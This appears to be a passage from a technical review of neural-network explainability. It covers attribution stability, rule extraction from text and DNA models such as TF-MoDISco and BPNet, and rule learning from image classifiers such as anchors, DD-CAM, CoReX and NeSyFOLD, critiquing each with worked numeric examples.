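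Their overall score averages SSIM, rank correlation and the overlap between the 100 highest-ranked values (the number shared divided by the number in at least one set). They rescale the rank correlations so that 0.5 means no relationship, but the table converts them back to the usual scale, where 0 means no relationship. The figures are for ImageNet, averaged over four networks. GradientSHAP is a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from gradients.

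| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| IG | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Grad-CAM ranked first on every network and dataset, partly because the test compares the two maps position by position without first reversing the rotation or shift in the second. If the object moves 20 pixels to the right, a correct map should move too, but the test counts this as instability. This lowers Grad-CAM's score least because its map on the convolutional networks has only 7 by 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, so the shift is smaller than one cell. The same shift would move the fine specks in an IG map to different positions.

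The study's retention figures, the shares of pairs that kept their prediction, are also hard to trust. One table gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet. Another gives the highest rate for each of the five changes across all networks and datasets, and those maxima average only 41%. The two tables can't both be right. If the second is right, almost no pairs kept their prediction after the shift, the brightening or the compression, and most of the results come from rotation and noise. On COCO, the researchers replaced each network's final layer and apparently did not train the new one, so the predictions there mean little.

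*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks and found different results for transformers. CAM methods had limited robustness on transformers with global attention, in which every patch can draw on every other. The most stable method on those networks was attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, but it located objects poorly. A stable map may therefore still be inaccurate. A map that never changed would get a perfect stability score, and in the weight randomisation test, guided backpropagation's maps stayed stable even after the network's learned weights had been replaced with random ones.

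### When there is an adversary

These manipulations mostly don't matter for debugging when a developer has trained the network herself and chosen the images, because nobody is running 300 optimisation steps to deceive her. Attributions highlighted the source tag on the horse photographs and the padding around the aeroplanes in unaltered images, and edits confirmed both findings. Ghorbani and colleagues' result with random noise is a reason not to read much into single pixels, but it doesn't undermine a highlight that recurs in the same region across hundreds of images.

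The reply is weaker if she trained the network with a penalty on its attributions, because this training can improve the attribution map without fixing the fault.

It fails when whoever supplies the model or the image benefits from a particular explanation. A company whose model is under audit may know which attribution method the auditor will use, and can train the model to look harmless under that method. Someone submitting a photograph with an insurance claim could alter it so that the attribution map directs the assessor away from a suspicious area. In both cases the predictions on ordinary test data would look normal.

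An auditor should therefore choose the images and the attribution method herself, and run the method on the model the company actually uses rather than accept the company's maps. Even then, changes in the model's predictions when its inputs change are better evidence, because the lender's hidden rule must affect its decisions on real applicants. But if the auditor changes only an applicant's race, the result may be a combination of traits that rarely occurs, and the detector may send it to the harmless rule. She can avoid this by comparing real applicants who differ in race but are otherwise closely matched, since a model that applied the harmless rule to them would no longer be discriminating.

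## Extracting rules from text and DNA models

The lender's hidden rule fits in one sentence, and an auditor would rather have that sentence than a thousand attribution maps. Rule extraction looks for such sentences by combining the attributions of many inputs. The general recipe has four steps:

1. Compute attributions for many inputs.
2. Collect the high-scoring pieces and look for patterns that recur.
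3. Turn the patterns into rules, such as "if the question contains this phrase, the answer is a number".
4. Apply the rules to new inputs and measure rule fidelity, the share of inputs on which they give the same output as the model.

The last step matters because a pattern can recur in the attributions without being enough to determine the output. Researchers often skip this step or measure something else instead.

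### Trigger phrases in questions

Sundararajan and colleagues tried the first half of this recipe on a network that classifies questions about tables by the type of answer they need, such as a number, a date, or a yes or no. Programmers have long written rules for this task by hand, using trigger phrases such as "when" at the start of a question that needs a date. To see which phrases the network had learned, the researchers computed IG attributions for the words of each question. Their baseline replaced every word with a zero vector. No real word has this vector, but training tends to shrink the vectors of unimportant words, so zero is a reasonable way to represent the absence of important words.

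Most of the highlighted words agreed with the handwritten rules, such as the rule that "how many" indicates a number. The attributions also suggested a new rule, that "total number" indicates a number. But the network had learned to treat "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, presumably because the name appeared in yes/no questions in the training data, such as one about whether Charles Oakley played more minutes than Robert Parish.

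The "total number" and "charles" rules may describe the network equally well, but only the "total number" rule is also true of questions themselves. Someone improving a handwritten system should adopt that rule and ignore the "charles" rule, which is more useful for debugging the network because it predicts where the network will fail. The paper illustrates these rules with a few questions and doesn't count how often the network follows them. One could measure this by replacing "charles" with other names, inserting "charles" into questions that need a number or a date, and counting how many predictions change.

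### Word contributions in a recurrent network

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, automated the search for phrases and tested the resulting rules. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a text one word at a time and stores what it has read in a list of numbers called the cell state. At word $t$ it updates the cell state to

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t.$$

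The forget gate $f_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state to keep, and $i_t\,\tilde{c}_t$ is what the new word adds. After the last word, $T$, the logit of class $i$ is $W_i\,(o_T \odot \tanh(c_T))$. Here $W_i$ holds the weights for that class, $o_T$ is another gate, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element.

The cell state starts at zero, so the final value of $\tanh(c_T)$ is the sum of the changes made at each word. Murdoch and Szlam use this to split the logit into one part per word. They define the contribution of word $j$ to class $i$ as

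$$\beta_{i,j} = \exp\Big(W_i\,\big(o_T \odot (\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1}))\big)\Big).$$

A contribution above 1 raises the class's score, one below 1 lowers it, and one of exactly 1 has no effect. The product of all the words' contributions is the exponential of the logit, so their logarithms add up to the logit. This satisfies completeness, with an empty cell state as the baseline.

These "cell difference" scores can give a word high credit for information that the network later erases. Suppose the cell state is a single number, and $o_T$ and the weight are both 1. The first word sets the state to 2. The second adds nothing, but its forget gate of 0.1 reduces the state to 0.2. The cell difference scores are 2.62 and 0.46, two large effects that mostly cancel to give 1.22. Murdoch and Szlam found that such scores produced many false positives, so they also tried "cell decomposition", which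 counts only what remains of each word's contribution in the final cell state. It gives the first word 1.22 and the second word 1.

Cell decomposition produces much cleaner highlights. For a question about who starred in a film, it gave nearly every word in the article a score of 1 and picked out "it stars" and the actor's name. But it misses the effect of a word that erases what came before it. In the example, it assigns no effect to the second word, even though the cell state would have stayed at 2 without that word.

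### From phrases to an ordered list

The contribution of a phrase, each time it occurs, is the product of its words' contributions. Murdoch and Szlam average this over every occurrence and compare the two classes:

$$S_1 = \frac{\text{average contribution to class 1}}{\text{average contribution to class 2}}.$$

Suppose a phrase occurs twice in a set of reviews. It contributes 3 and 5 to "positive", and 0.5 and 0.3 to "negative". The averages are 4 and 0.4, so its score for "positive" is 10 and its score for "negative" is 1/10. The method keeps the larger score and assigns the phrase to "positive". The formula doesn't require a phrase to occur often, so a single unusual review can move a rare phrase up the list.

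There are too many possible phrases to score them all, so Murdoch and Szlam considered only runs of consecutive words that each contributed more than 1.1 to a class. This gave them phrases of one to five words, which they sorted by score to make a list of rules. To classify a review, a program goes down the list until it finds a phrase that the review contains, then outputs that phrase's class. If "worst customer service ever" is above "great food and great service" in the list, a review that contains both is classified as negative.

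They tested the method on Yelp reviews, on single sentences from film reviews, and on WikiMovies, a set of more than 100,000 questions about films, paired with Wikipedia articles that contain the answers. For WikiMovies, each pattern had to end at a possible answer, as in "written by" followed by a name. The table gives accuracy on test data.

| | Yelp | Film-review sentences | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
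| LSTM | 95.3% | 87.3% | 80.1% |
| Rules from cell decomposition | 86.5% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Rules from cell difference | 81.2% | 77.4% | 69.4% |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0% | 68.0% | 57.4% |

The choice of attribution method affects how well the extracted rules perform. On WikiMovies, rules based on gradients did as well as those from cell decomposition when the question gave an actor and asked for a film, with 78% each. They did far worse when the question asked for a film's director (45% against 86%) or genre (21% against 65%). However, the gradient scores measured only the size of each word's gradient, and the paper didn't test IG, so these results aren't evidence against IG.

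Some of the rules' errors come from ignoring context, because the program stops at the first matching phrase. "Gets the job done" and "witty dialogue" are sensible signs of a positive review, but the rules based on them misclassified one sentence that went on to call the film "a sleepy afternoon rental" and another that complained about how the dialogue was delivered. The LSTM classified both sentences correctly.

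An older classifier based only on which words a sentence contains reached 82.6% accuracy on the film-review sentences, better than any of the rule lists. Someone who just wants a simple and accurate classifier would do better to train one directly, so the extracted rules are worth having only if they describe the LSTM.

### Accuracy is not fidelity

Murdoch and Szlam measured how often the rules matched the true labels, not how often they matched the network. They write that their WikiMovies rules approximate the LSTM "with less than 6% error", but this is the gap between two accuracies, 80.1% and 74.3%. The rules disagree with the network on at least 5.8% of the questions, and possibly on many more.

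If the network is right on a share $a$ of the inputs and the rules on a share $b$, then

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|.$$

Fidelity is lowest when the network and the rules never err on the same input, and highest when they agree as often as their accuracies allow. For WikiMovies, it could be anywhere from 54.4% to 94.2%. For Yelp, it could be from 81.8% to 91.2% for the rules from cell decomposition and from 60.3% to 69.7% for the gradient rules. These ranges don't overlap, so the rules from cell decomposition must follow the LSTM more closely than the gradient rules.

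*xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which describes a system for extracting logical rules from neural networks, also treats similar accuracies for the network and the rules as a sign of high fidelity. One network was 96.3% accurate, and the rules extracted from it were 94% accurate. If both figures come from the same inputs, fidelity was at least 90.3%, so the inference is sound here. This inference works only when both accuracies are close to 100%.

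Even when fidelity is measured directly, it can overstate how well the rules match the model, because the two may agree mainly on easy inputs that both get right. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *J-Miner*, using classifiers fine-tuned from small language models. Their rules use the model's internal activity instead of input attributions. The researchers translate this activity into words and record which words are active. For example, "worse" and "amazing" can both be active for a text that contains neither. A rule then adds up the weights of the active words to reach a decision.

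On six binary classification tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or toxic comments, a rule with one such word reproduced 76.7% of the classifiers' decisions on average, and rules with 16 words reproduced 88.8%. But on the 281 test examples that the classifiers got wrong, the rules reproduced only 66.2% of their decisions, where chance would give 50%. Gao and colleagues then refitted the weights to the true labels instead of the classifiers' decisions, and average fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7%. A developer who extracts rules to find a model's faults should therefore measure fidelity separately on its errors.

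These results are also discouraging for rules based on the words in the text. On five of the tasks, rules that checked for 32 literal words matched the classifiers 74.6% of the time, compared with 91.6% for rules with 16 internal variables. Phrases chosen by attribution might do better than single words, but Gao and colleagues didn't test them.

They also trained a small network to predict the internal variables from the text, so that the rules could run without the original classifier. This version matched the classifiers' decisions 91.1% of the time but the original rules' decisions only 88.2% of the time. Extra training on the classifiers' decisions raised the match with the classifiers to 93.3% and slightly lowered the match with the original rules, to 87.9%. The improvement came from errors in the predicted variables that happened to move the rules' output towards the classifiers' decisions.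 High fidelity is thus evidence that the rules predict the model's decisions, but not that they reach them the same way the model does.

### From scores on bases to motifs

Researchers use the recipe most routinely on DNA. A DNA sequence is a string of bases, each written A, C, G or T. Proteins called transcription factors help switch genes on and off by binding to short patterns in the sequence, called motifs. Laboratories can measure where a protein binds across the genome, and a network can learn to predict these measurements from the sequence. Biologists want to know which patterns the network uses, because those may be the motifs the protein binds to.

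The attributions often come from DeepLIFT, with a shuffled copy of the sequence as the baseline. DeepLIFT replaces the gradient with a multiplier, which is the change in output from the baseline divided by the change in input. For the saturating function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the multiplier is 1/2 and the contribution is $1/2 \times 2 = 1$, the same as IG gives.

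Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe a program that turns these scores into motifs:

1. Slide a window along every sequence and add up the scores inside it. Keep windows whose totals stand out from those of shuffled sequences or from an estimate of the noise.
2. Extend each of these windows a little on both sides to make a segment.
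3. Compare the segments with each other at different alignments, including the reversed reading of the opposite DNA strand.
4. Group similar segments into clusters.
5. Line up the segments in each cluster and average their scores to get a motif. Then trim the motif, split clusters that seem to mix two motifs, and merge motifs that are nearly the same.

The comparison uses both the scores of the bases that are present and hypothetical scores, which estimate what each of the other three bases would have scored in the same place. With gradient × input, for example, an absent base has an input of 0 and so scores 0, but its gradient still indicates how the network would respond to it. Two segments with different bases at some position can therefore still look alike if the network responds most strongly to the same base there.

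Ordinary correlation proved a poor way to compare segments because a single large score can dominate it. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a segment with scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1). Its correlation with (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0), which matches it at one position, is 0.98. Its correlation with (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1), which matches it at six, is only 0.87. They instead use

$$\frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(x_i y_i)\,\min(|x_i|, |y_i|)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, |y_i|)},$$

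which divides the amount the two segments share by the most they could share. This gives 4/11 for the segment that matches at one position and 7/11 for the one that matches at six.

The program has many settings that its developers chose by trial and error. By default, at least 3% of windows pass the first step even if fewer stand out from the noise. A network that has learned nothing will therefore still produce segments, and the later steps have to filter them out.

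### Spacing rules and laboratory tests

A list of motifs is only part of a rule, because binding also depends on how the motifs are arranged. *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) studied this with BPNet, a network that predicts the binding signal at each base. For the protein Nanog, the network had learned a preference for motifs about 10.5 bases apart. The DNA helix makes one full turn in that distance, so motifs with this spacing are on the same side of the helix.

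Motifs can also recur in a fixed arrangement for reasons unrelated to binding. Avsec and colleagues found that most cases of rigidly fixed spacing came from retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. Two motifs inside such a stretch are always the same distance apart, whether or not the distance affects binding. Researchers can test whether the network has learned to use the distance by inserting the motifs into random sequences at various distances and checking whether its prediction changes. Only a laboratory test can show whether the distance affects binding in cells.

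Dalal, McAnany and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test in *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model*. They trained BPNet on the binding of five proteins in mouse stem cells. When they inserted motifs into random sequences, the network predicted that a nearby motif for the protein TFAP2C would increase binding of another protein, TEAD4, more than 2.5-fold. The effect weakened with distance and was mainly one-way, as a single TEAD4 motif raised predicted TFAP2C binding less than 1.5-fold.

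Dalal and colleagues then changed the distance between the two motifs in three enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes. They attached each enhancer to a gene for a light-producing enzyme, so that more light meant a more active enhancer. As expected, moving the motifs from 20 to 60 bases apart made one enhancer less active, and moving them closer together made the other two more active. Chance alone would give the right direction in all three cases one time in eight, so the directions alone are modest evidence.

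A further experiment strengthens the case by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make the 20-to-60 change in the cells' own DNA. TEAD4 binding and two markers of enhancer activity fell at that enhancer. Other enhancers stayed the same, so it is unlikely that the editing had simply disturbed the cells.

The network also learned a long motif made of two TEAD4 sites side by side. Biologists had found it before but often missed it because its sequence varies a great deal. Motifs are traditionally described by counting how often each base occurs at each position. When Dalal and colleagues searched the genome with such counts, many of the matches showed little sign of binding, while matches chosen with the help of attributions consistently showed signs of it. The most frequent versions of this motif aren't the ones that bind most strongly, so counting bases gives a poor rule for predicting binding.

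For another enhancer, BPNet predicted much more binding when a strong double TEAD4 site replaced a single one, and the change made the enhancer more than eight times as active. When a weak double site replaced the single one, BPNet predicted less binding, but the enhancer became 1.9 times as active. BPNet was trained to predict binding, and a rule about binding doesn't always hold for activity.

### A public collection of motifs

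JASPAR, a database of DNA-binding patterns that biologists have used for over 20 years, now includes motifs extracted in this way. In *JASPAR 2026*, Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues (2025) trained 1,259 BPNet models, one for each set of human binding measurements. They applied DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco to each model and grouped the motifs by protein. This produced 353 motif patterns for 240 proteins, with one primary pattern for each protein and 113 alternatives.

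These numbers show how widely researchers can apply the recipe, but they aren't a success rate. The collection includes only motifs supported by experiments on the protein outside living cells, and the curators checked the motifs by matching them to existing profiles. The collection would look the same if the recipe had failed for another 60 proteins. The check also works against discovery, because a correct new motif would have no existing profile to match. Ovek Baydar and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on existing profiles and give it as a reason to keep maintaining them.

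### Attributions that exposed an enzyme

The recipe can also reveal a fault in the measurements. In some experiments, researchers find which parts of the genome are open to proteins by adding an enzyme that cuts DNA wherever it can reach. ATAC-seq uses the enzyme Tn5. In *ChromBPNet*, Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the total number of cuts in each region and how the cuts are distributed along it.

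They computed DeepLIFT attributions for the two outputs separately. The attributions for the total fell on the motifs of well-known transcription factors. Those for the distribution also highlighted many bases that matched no known protein, and TF-MoDISco grouped these into motifs resembling the sequences that Tn5 prefers to cut. The network had learned the enzyme's preferences as a shortcut. Its predictions were accurate because these preferences do affect where the cuts fall, but a biologist reading the motifs would have mistaken them for a property of the cell.

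Pampari and colleagues corrected this by training one network on closed regions of the genome, where the few cuts mostly reflect the enzyme's preferences. They froze that network and trained a second one alongside it, so that the second had to learn only what the enzyme's preferences didn't explain. They then disconnected the first network to get corrected predictions, and the Tn5 motifs disappeared from the attributions. If the first network had learned real motifs, the correction would have removed those too, so they checked it with TF-MoDISco and found none.

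Cleaner attributions don't prove that a correction worked, but two other results suggest that this one did. One involves GATA1, a protein that the tested cells don't produce. Before the correction, the predicted cuts dipped at GATA1 motifs, as if a bound protein were shielding the DNA, but the dip disappeared after the correction.

The other result compares ATAC-seq with DNase-seq, which uses a different enzyme, on the same kind of cell. The measured distributions of cuts from the two methods were 0.81 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical. Predictions from separately trained networks were 0.58 apart before the correction and 0.26 after it. Some of this improvement may come from removing fine detail, which makes any two distributions more alike, but the two methods' attributions also became more similar.

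After the correction, Pampari and colleagues found between 41 and 60 distinct motifs in each of five human cell lines. Some appeared in all five lines, and others appeared only in cells that make the matching protein.

### Motifs that the recipe misses or invents

Standard attributions add up a base's effects over the whole output, so opposite effects can cancel. If a motif lowers the signal by 3 in the middle of a region and raises it by 1.5 on each side, its total is 0 and TF-MoDISco discards it at its first step. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by computing separate attributions for each position in the output.

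In fruit fly embryos, they found that repeats of the letters CA make the DNA less accessible at the repeat and slightly more accessible on either side. At one enhancer where this happened, the standard attributions showed nothing, because they explain only the network's predicted total. When they replaced 712 such repeats with random bases, the predicted dips flattened while the predicted totals hardly changed.

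A motif can also be missing because the network never learned it. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* compares a network that predicts signals at single bases with an older, coarser one for the same immune cells. It finds 23 groups of motifs that appear significantly more often in the finer network's attributions. The comparison favours the finer network because it includes only sequences which that network predicted better. Still, the result is a reason not to dismiss a pattern as biologically unimportant just because it's absent from one network's motifs.

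Motif extraction can also have the opposite problem and return spurious motifs. Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, report that clustering DeepLIFT-style scores with TF-MoDISco recovered many of the right motifs but also produced duplicates and patterns that matched nothing relevant. They blame noisy scores and fragile clustering, and add that finding the motifs usually takes more than ten times as long as training the network. They instead designed a network so that each first-layer filter learns one motif, which a researcher can read directly without attributions.

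Their tests on simulated DNA are the most convincing because they knew which motifs were present. On real data, a pattern that matches no known motif could be an error or a discovery. JASPAR's selection leaves such patterns out, so it may exclude discoveries as well as errors.

### Why DNA suits the recipe

DNA has a fixed alphabet of four letters, and a protein's motif occurs at thousands of places in the genome with mostly the same letters. A program can therefore line up the occurrences and average their attribution scores, which removes much of the noise. If each score has an independent random error of 1, the average of 100 scores has an error of 0.1. The recipe is therefore usable even when the attributions for any single sequence are too noisy to trust. But averaging doesn't remove errors that recur in the same form, which is why the preferences of Tn5 looked like motifs.

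Rules are also relatively easy to check in DNA models. A researcher can shuffle a sequence or move a motif, and the result is still a string of the same four letters that the network can process and a laboratory can synthesise. An image with a grey square over a bird is much less like the training data. Researchers can also compare extracted rules with databases of known motifs. The molecule tests showed that a network can classify almost perfectly while following the wrong rule, so rules extracted from an accurate network still need some evidence from outside it.

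Text meets these conditions only partly. Words recur, but many different words can express the same meaning, and "witty dialogue" can occur in a bad review. Photographs lack even a fixed vocabulary. Two pictures of the same beak may not share a single pixel value, so a program can't simply line up the highlighted pixels and count what recurs.

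## Extracting rules from image classifiers

A single pixel makes a poor condition for a rule because what it shows changes from picture to picture. The pixel in row 50, column 80 may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next, so a condition on its colour isn't useful for defining a sparrow. Rules for images need conditions on larger features, such as "there is a beak". A program can get these features by cutting the picture into segments or by using the patterns that the network has learned to detect. Clustering attribution maps into strategies is only a partial solution, because a person still has to put each strategy into words.

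### Sufficient conditions for one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME, proposed anchors in 2018. An anchor is a set of features that almost guarantees the prediction for one input, even if the other features change. For a photograph, the features are image segments. The method keeps the segments in a candidate anchor, replaces a random selection of the others, for example with pieces of another picture, and records how often the prediction stays the same.

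Let $x$ be the photograph, $z$ a randomly altered copy, and $A(z)$ the event that $z$ still contains every segment in the anchor. Then

$$\text{precision} = \Pr[f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z)], \qquad \text{coverage} = \Pr[A(z)].$$

Suppose a photograph of a beagle has three segments (head, body and grass), and each is replaced with probability 1/2. The network outputs "beagle" if the head is visible, or if the body and the grass are both visible.

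| Candidate anchor | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 100% |
| Body | 75% | 50% |
| Head | 100% | 50% |
| Body and grass | 100% | 25% |

The method looks for the anchor with the highest coverage among those whose precision exceeds a threshold, such as 95%, so it returns the head. A developer who sees only this anchor won't learn that grass can also be part of a sufficient condition.

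An anchor's coverage estimates how many inputs it applies to, which is more useful for tables than for photographs. An anchor such as "income above 50,000" applies to many loan applicants. A particular segment of a photograph appears in no other photograph, so its coverage refers only to altered copies of the same picture. An image anchor therefore explains one prediction but doesn't provide a general rule for the class.

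### A minimal set of internal units

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2026) looks for sufficient conditions inside the network. Each condition is a set of units, which are either feature maps in the last convolutional layer of a convolutional network or patches entering the last block of a vision transformer. A set is sufficient if the network still ranks the same class first when all other units are set to zero. A sufficient set is 1-minimal if removing any single unit changes the prediction.

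DD-CAM's search adapts delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program down to the part that causes the crash. Suppose there are eight units, and the prediction depends on both units 2 and 4. Zeroing units 1 to 4 changes the prediction, but zeroing 5 to 8 doesn't, so the search discards 5 to 8. Each half of the remaining four contains a unit the prediction depends on, so the search tries single units instead. It discards unit 1 and then unit 3, and stops at units 2 and 4. DD-CAM then weights each remaining unit by how much the class's logit falls without it, and combines the units into a heatmap.

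In networks such as ResNet-50, the units contribute to the class scores independently, and DD-CAM tests each unit only once. Khadka and colleagues state that this also guarantees a 1-minimal set, but the set may not be 1-minimal if some units count against the class. Suppose three units add 3, 3 and −4 to the class's lead over its only rival. Removing the first would turn the lead of 2 into −1, so DD-CAM keeps it, and it keeps the second for the same reason. It then discards the third, which raises the lead to 6. Either of the first two units can now be removed, because the other gives a lead of 3 by itself. Repeating the pass until no more units can be removed would correct this.

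Such a set can't serve as a general rule, because it has to hold only while the rest of the layer is switched off. In the example, the second unit is sufficient when the other two are zero, but the lead is −1 in a picture that activates the second and third units. An anchor, unlike DD-CAM's set, has to hold while the rest of the picture varies.

When used to locate disease on 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's heatmaps had an average overlap of 0.263 with radiologists' boxes, compared with 0.181 for the next best method and 0.060 for Grad-CAM. On photographs, DD-CAM had the best result in 15 of 18 comparisons of faithfulness. In the networks with independent units, though, its lead over Grad-CAM on the combined score was slight (0.809 against 0.801), and it took about 64 times as long. Khadka and colleagues don't report how many units the minimal sets contain, so it's hard to judge how much simpler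 these explanations are.

### Splitting a heatmap into concepts

A rule can apply to many images only if its conditions can recur. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues developed from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), derives these conditions from the network's filters. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces one feature map, or channel. CRP passes the class score back to a chosen layer, sets every filter's share of the score to zero except those of the selected filters, and passes the remaining shares back to the pixels.

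Suppose the score for "teapot" is 3.0, and LRP assigns 2.0 of it to a filter that detects spouts, 1.5 to one that detects handles and −0.5 to one that detects painted flowers. CRP separates these contributions into one heatmap per filter. If the backward rule conserves the score, the pixel values in the three heatmaps sum to 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5, and adding the heatmaps together gives the ordinary LRP map.

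CRP helps a person work out what a filter detects by collecting the images in which that filter contributed most to the class score. These can differ from the images that activate the filter most strongly, because a filter may respond to grass without affecting the score for "teapot". The method assumes that each filter represents one concept.

### Teapots, vases and relations

Even separate heatmaps can't express how the concepts are arranged. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, therefore combine CRP with a program that learns logical rules. They call the method CoReX, and one of their tests uses a VGG-16 network that distinguishes teapots from vases:

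1. Divide 331 photographs into teapots and vases according to the network's outputs, not their true labels.
2. Use CRP to compute each filter's contribution in the last convolutional layer, and keep the filters whose contributions exceed a threshold.
3. Find where each remaining concept appears in the photograph and draw a polygon around it.
4. Record how the polygons are arranged, as facts such as "the spout is to the right of the handle".
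5. Give these facts to Aleph, the rule-learning program. Aleph picks a teapot, builds the most specific rule that fits it, and searches for a more general version that covers other teapots but not vases. It then sets aside the teapots that the rule covers and starts again with another.

One rule is that a photograph shows a teapot if a spout appears to the right of a handle and both count in favour of "teapot". It covers only teapots that face right, so teapots facing other ways need different rules.

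The rules agreed with the network on 99.7% of the photographs, or all but one, so their accuracy on these photographs is within 0.3 percentage points of the network's. But Aleph apparently learned the rules from the same photographs, so the 99.7% agreement doesn't show how well the rules would predict the network's output on new ones. In their main results, Finzel and colleagues report how many concepts the rules contain, ten for teapots, but not how many rules there are.

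In a separate test with bird images, four experts ranked heatmaps combined with verbal rules above either alone. The experts agreed moderately with one another about sparrows but hardly at all about blackbirds. Their preference for the combined explanation also doesn't show that it helped them understand the network better.

### Filters as true-or-false conditions

*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) learns rules from the filters' activity without computing pixel attributions. It turns each filter in a layer into a true-or-false condition. It adds up the absolute values in the filter's feature map and counts the filter as active if the sum exceeds the filter's average total over the training images. This loses a good deal of information. If the average is 40, for example, totals of 41 and 400 both count as active, while 39 counts as inactive.

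ERIC then builds a decision tree that predicts the network's output. Each branch divides the images by whether one filter is active, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. The researchers trained VGG-16 networks on every combination of three out of five kinds of road scene. The extracted programs had 25 to 36 rules, and their test accuracy was 0.1 to 21.3 percentage points lower than the networks', with an average gap of about 10 points. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, a program with 25 rules was 90.3% accurate, compared with 94.7% for the network.

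One of these rules is that a picture with a crowd and no grass shows a street. The rule works when the only alternatives are desert roads and forest roads, but it would be a poor definition of a street.

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) uses a similar threshold but learns rules with exceptions, such as "bathroom if there is a bathtub, unless there is a bed". The learning program first finds conditions that many images of a class meet, then learns exceptions to exclude images of other classes that also meet them. The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies determines the output. In a second version, the researchers train the network further so that each class strongly activates only a few filters.

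The table compares these systems on photographs of rooms and, in the last row, traffic signs. Each of the last three columns gives rule fidelity, accuracy and the total number of conditions in the rules.

| Classes | Network's accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD, few filters per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 89% / 89% / 52 | 93% / 92% / 28 | 93% / 92% / 12 |
| 3 | 94% | 82% / 81% / 118 | 85% / 84% / 49 | 87% / 86% / 16 |
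| 5 | 85% | 65% / 63% / 171 | 67% / 64% / 131 | 70% / 67% / 30 |
| 10 | 70% | 39% / 36% / 208 | 46% / 42% / 131 | 49% / 44% / 65 |
| 43 (signs) | 98% | 73% / 73% / 626 | 75% / 75% / 418 | 85% / 85% / 99 |

Padalkar and colleagues report the number of conditions in a rule set, not the number of rules. Restricting each class to a few filters makes the rules much shorter without reducing their fidelity. With ten kinds of room, however, even the best rules disagree with the network on about half of the images, so an auditor could learn little about the network from them. The rules do better on traffic signs even though there are more classes, and Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the signs' sharp edges. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces the loss of accuracy to making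 the filters binary only after training.

### A transformer trained to use rules

One remedy is to train the network to produce values near 0 or 1 from the start. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) does this in NeSyViT, which replaces a transformer's final layer with 128 neurons whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Training pushes these outputs towards either end of the range, keeps most of them near 0, and makes images of the same class activate similar neurons. NeSyViT then rounds the outputs and learns rules from them as NeSyFOLD does.

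| Classes | Ordinary transformer's accuracy | NeSyViT's accuracy | Rules | Different neurons used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 98% | 99% | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 90% | 98% | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 76% | 94% | 10 | 12 |
| 43 (signs) | 99% | 98% | 43 | 44 |

NeSyViT thus usually gains accuracy, and otherwise loses very little. The gain may come from the new training method rather than from the rules. Putting an ordinary classifier on top of the same 128 neurons could test this.

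The rules also don't explain the ordinary transformer. Padalkar and Gupta compare the two models' accuracies but don't report how often the models agree. With ten classes, the accuracies of 94% and 76% imply that the models disagree on at least 18% of the images, so the rules' fidelity to the ordinary transformer is at most 82%. The rules do determine the new model's outputs, because they replace its final layer.

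There is about one rule per class, and each rule uses about one neuron. Since training encourages each neuron to respond mainly to one class, a rule may amount to "output 'kitchen' if the kitchen neuron is active". Such a rule is short because the transformer has already done the classification, and the rule doesn't explain how the transformer recognises a kitchen.

### Naming the concepts

A rule such as "street if filter 334 is active and filter 12 is not" means little to most people until someone names the filters. ERIC, NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT learn their rules from how strongly each filter or neuron responds to an image. The location of the response matters only for naming, for which NeSyFOLD uses the filters' feature maps and NeSyViT uses attention-based heatmaps.

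In ERIC, a person names each filter by looking at the ten images that activate it most strongly. Some filters are easy to name, such as one that responds to crowds and another that responds to cars. Townsend and colleagues found others difficult. They called one filter "grey" because several of its images had large grey areas. They called another "TreesMisc" because its images had no obvious common feature, so a rule that uses this name looks more informative than it is.

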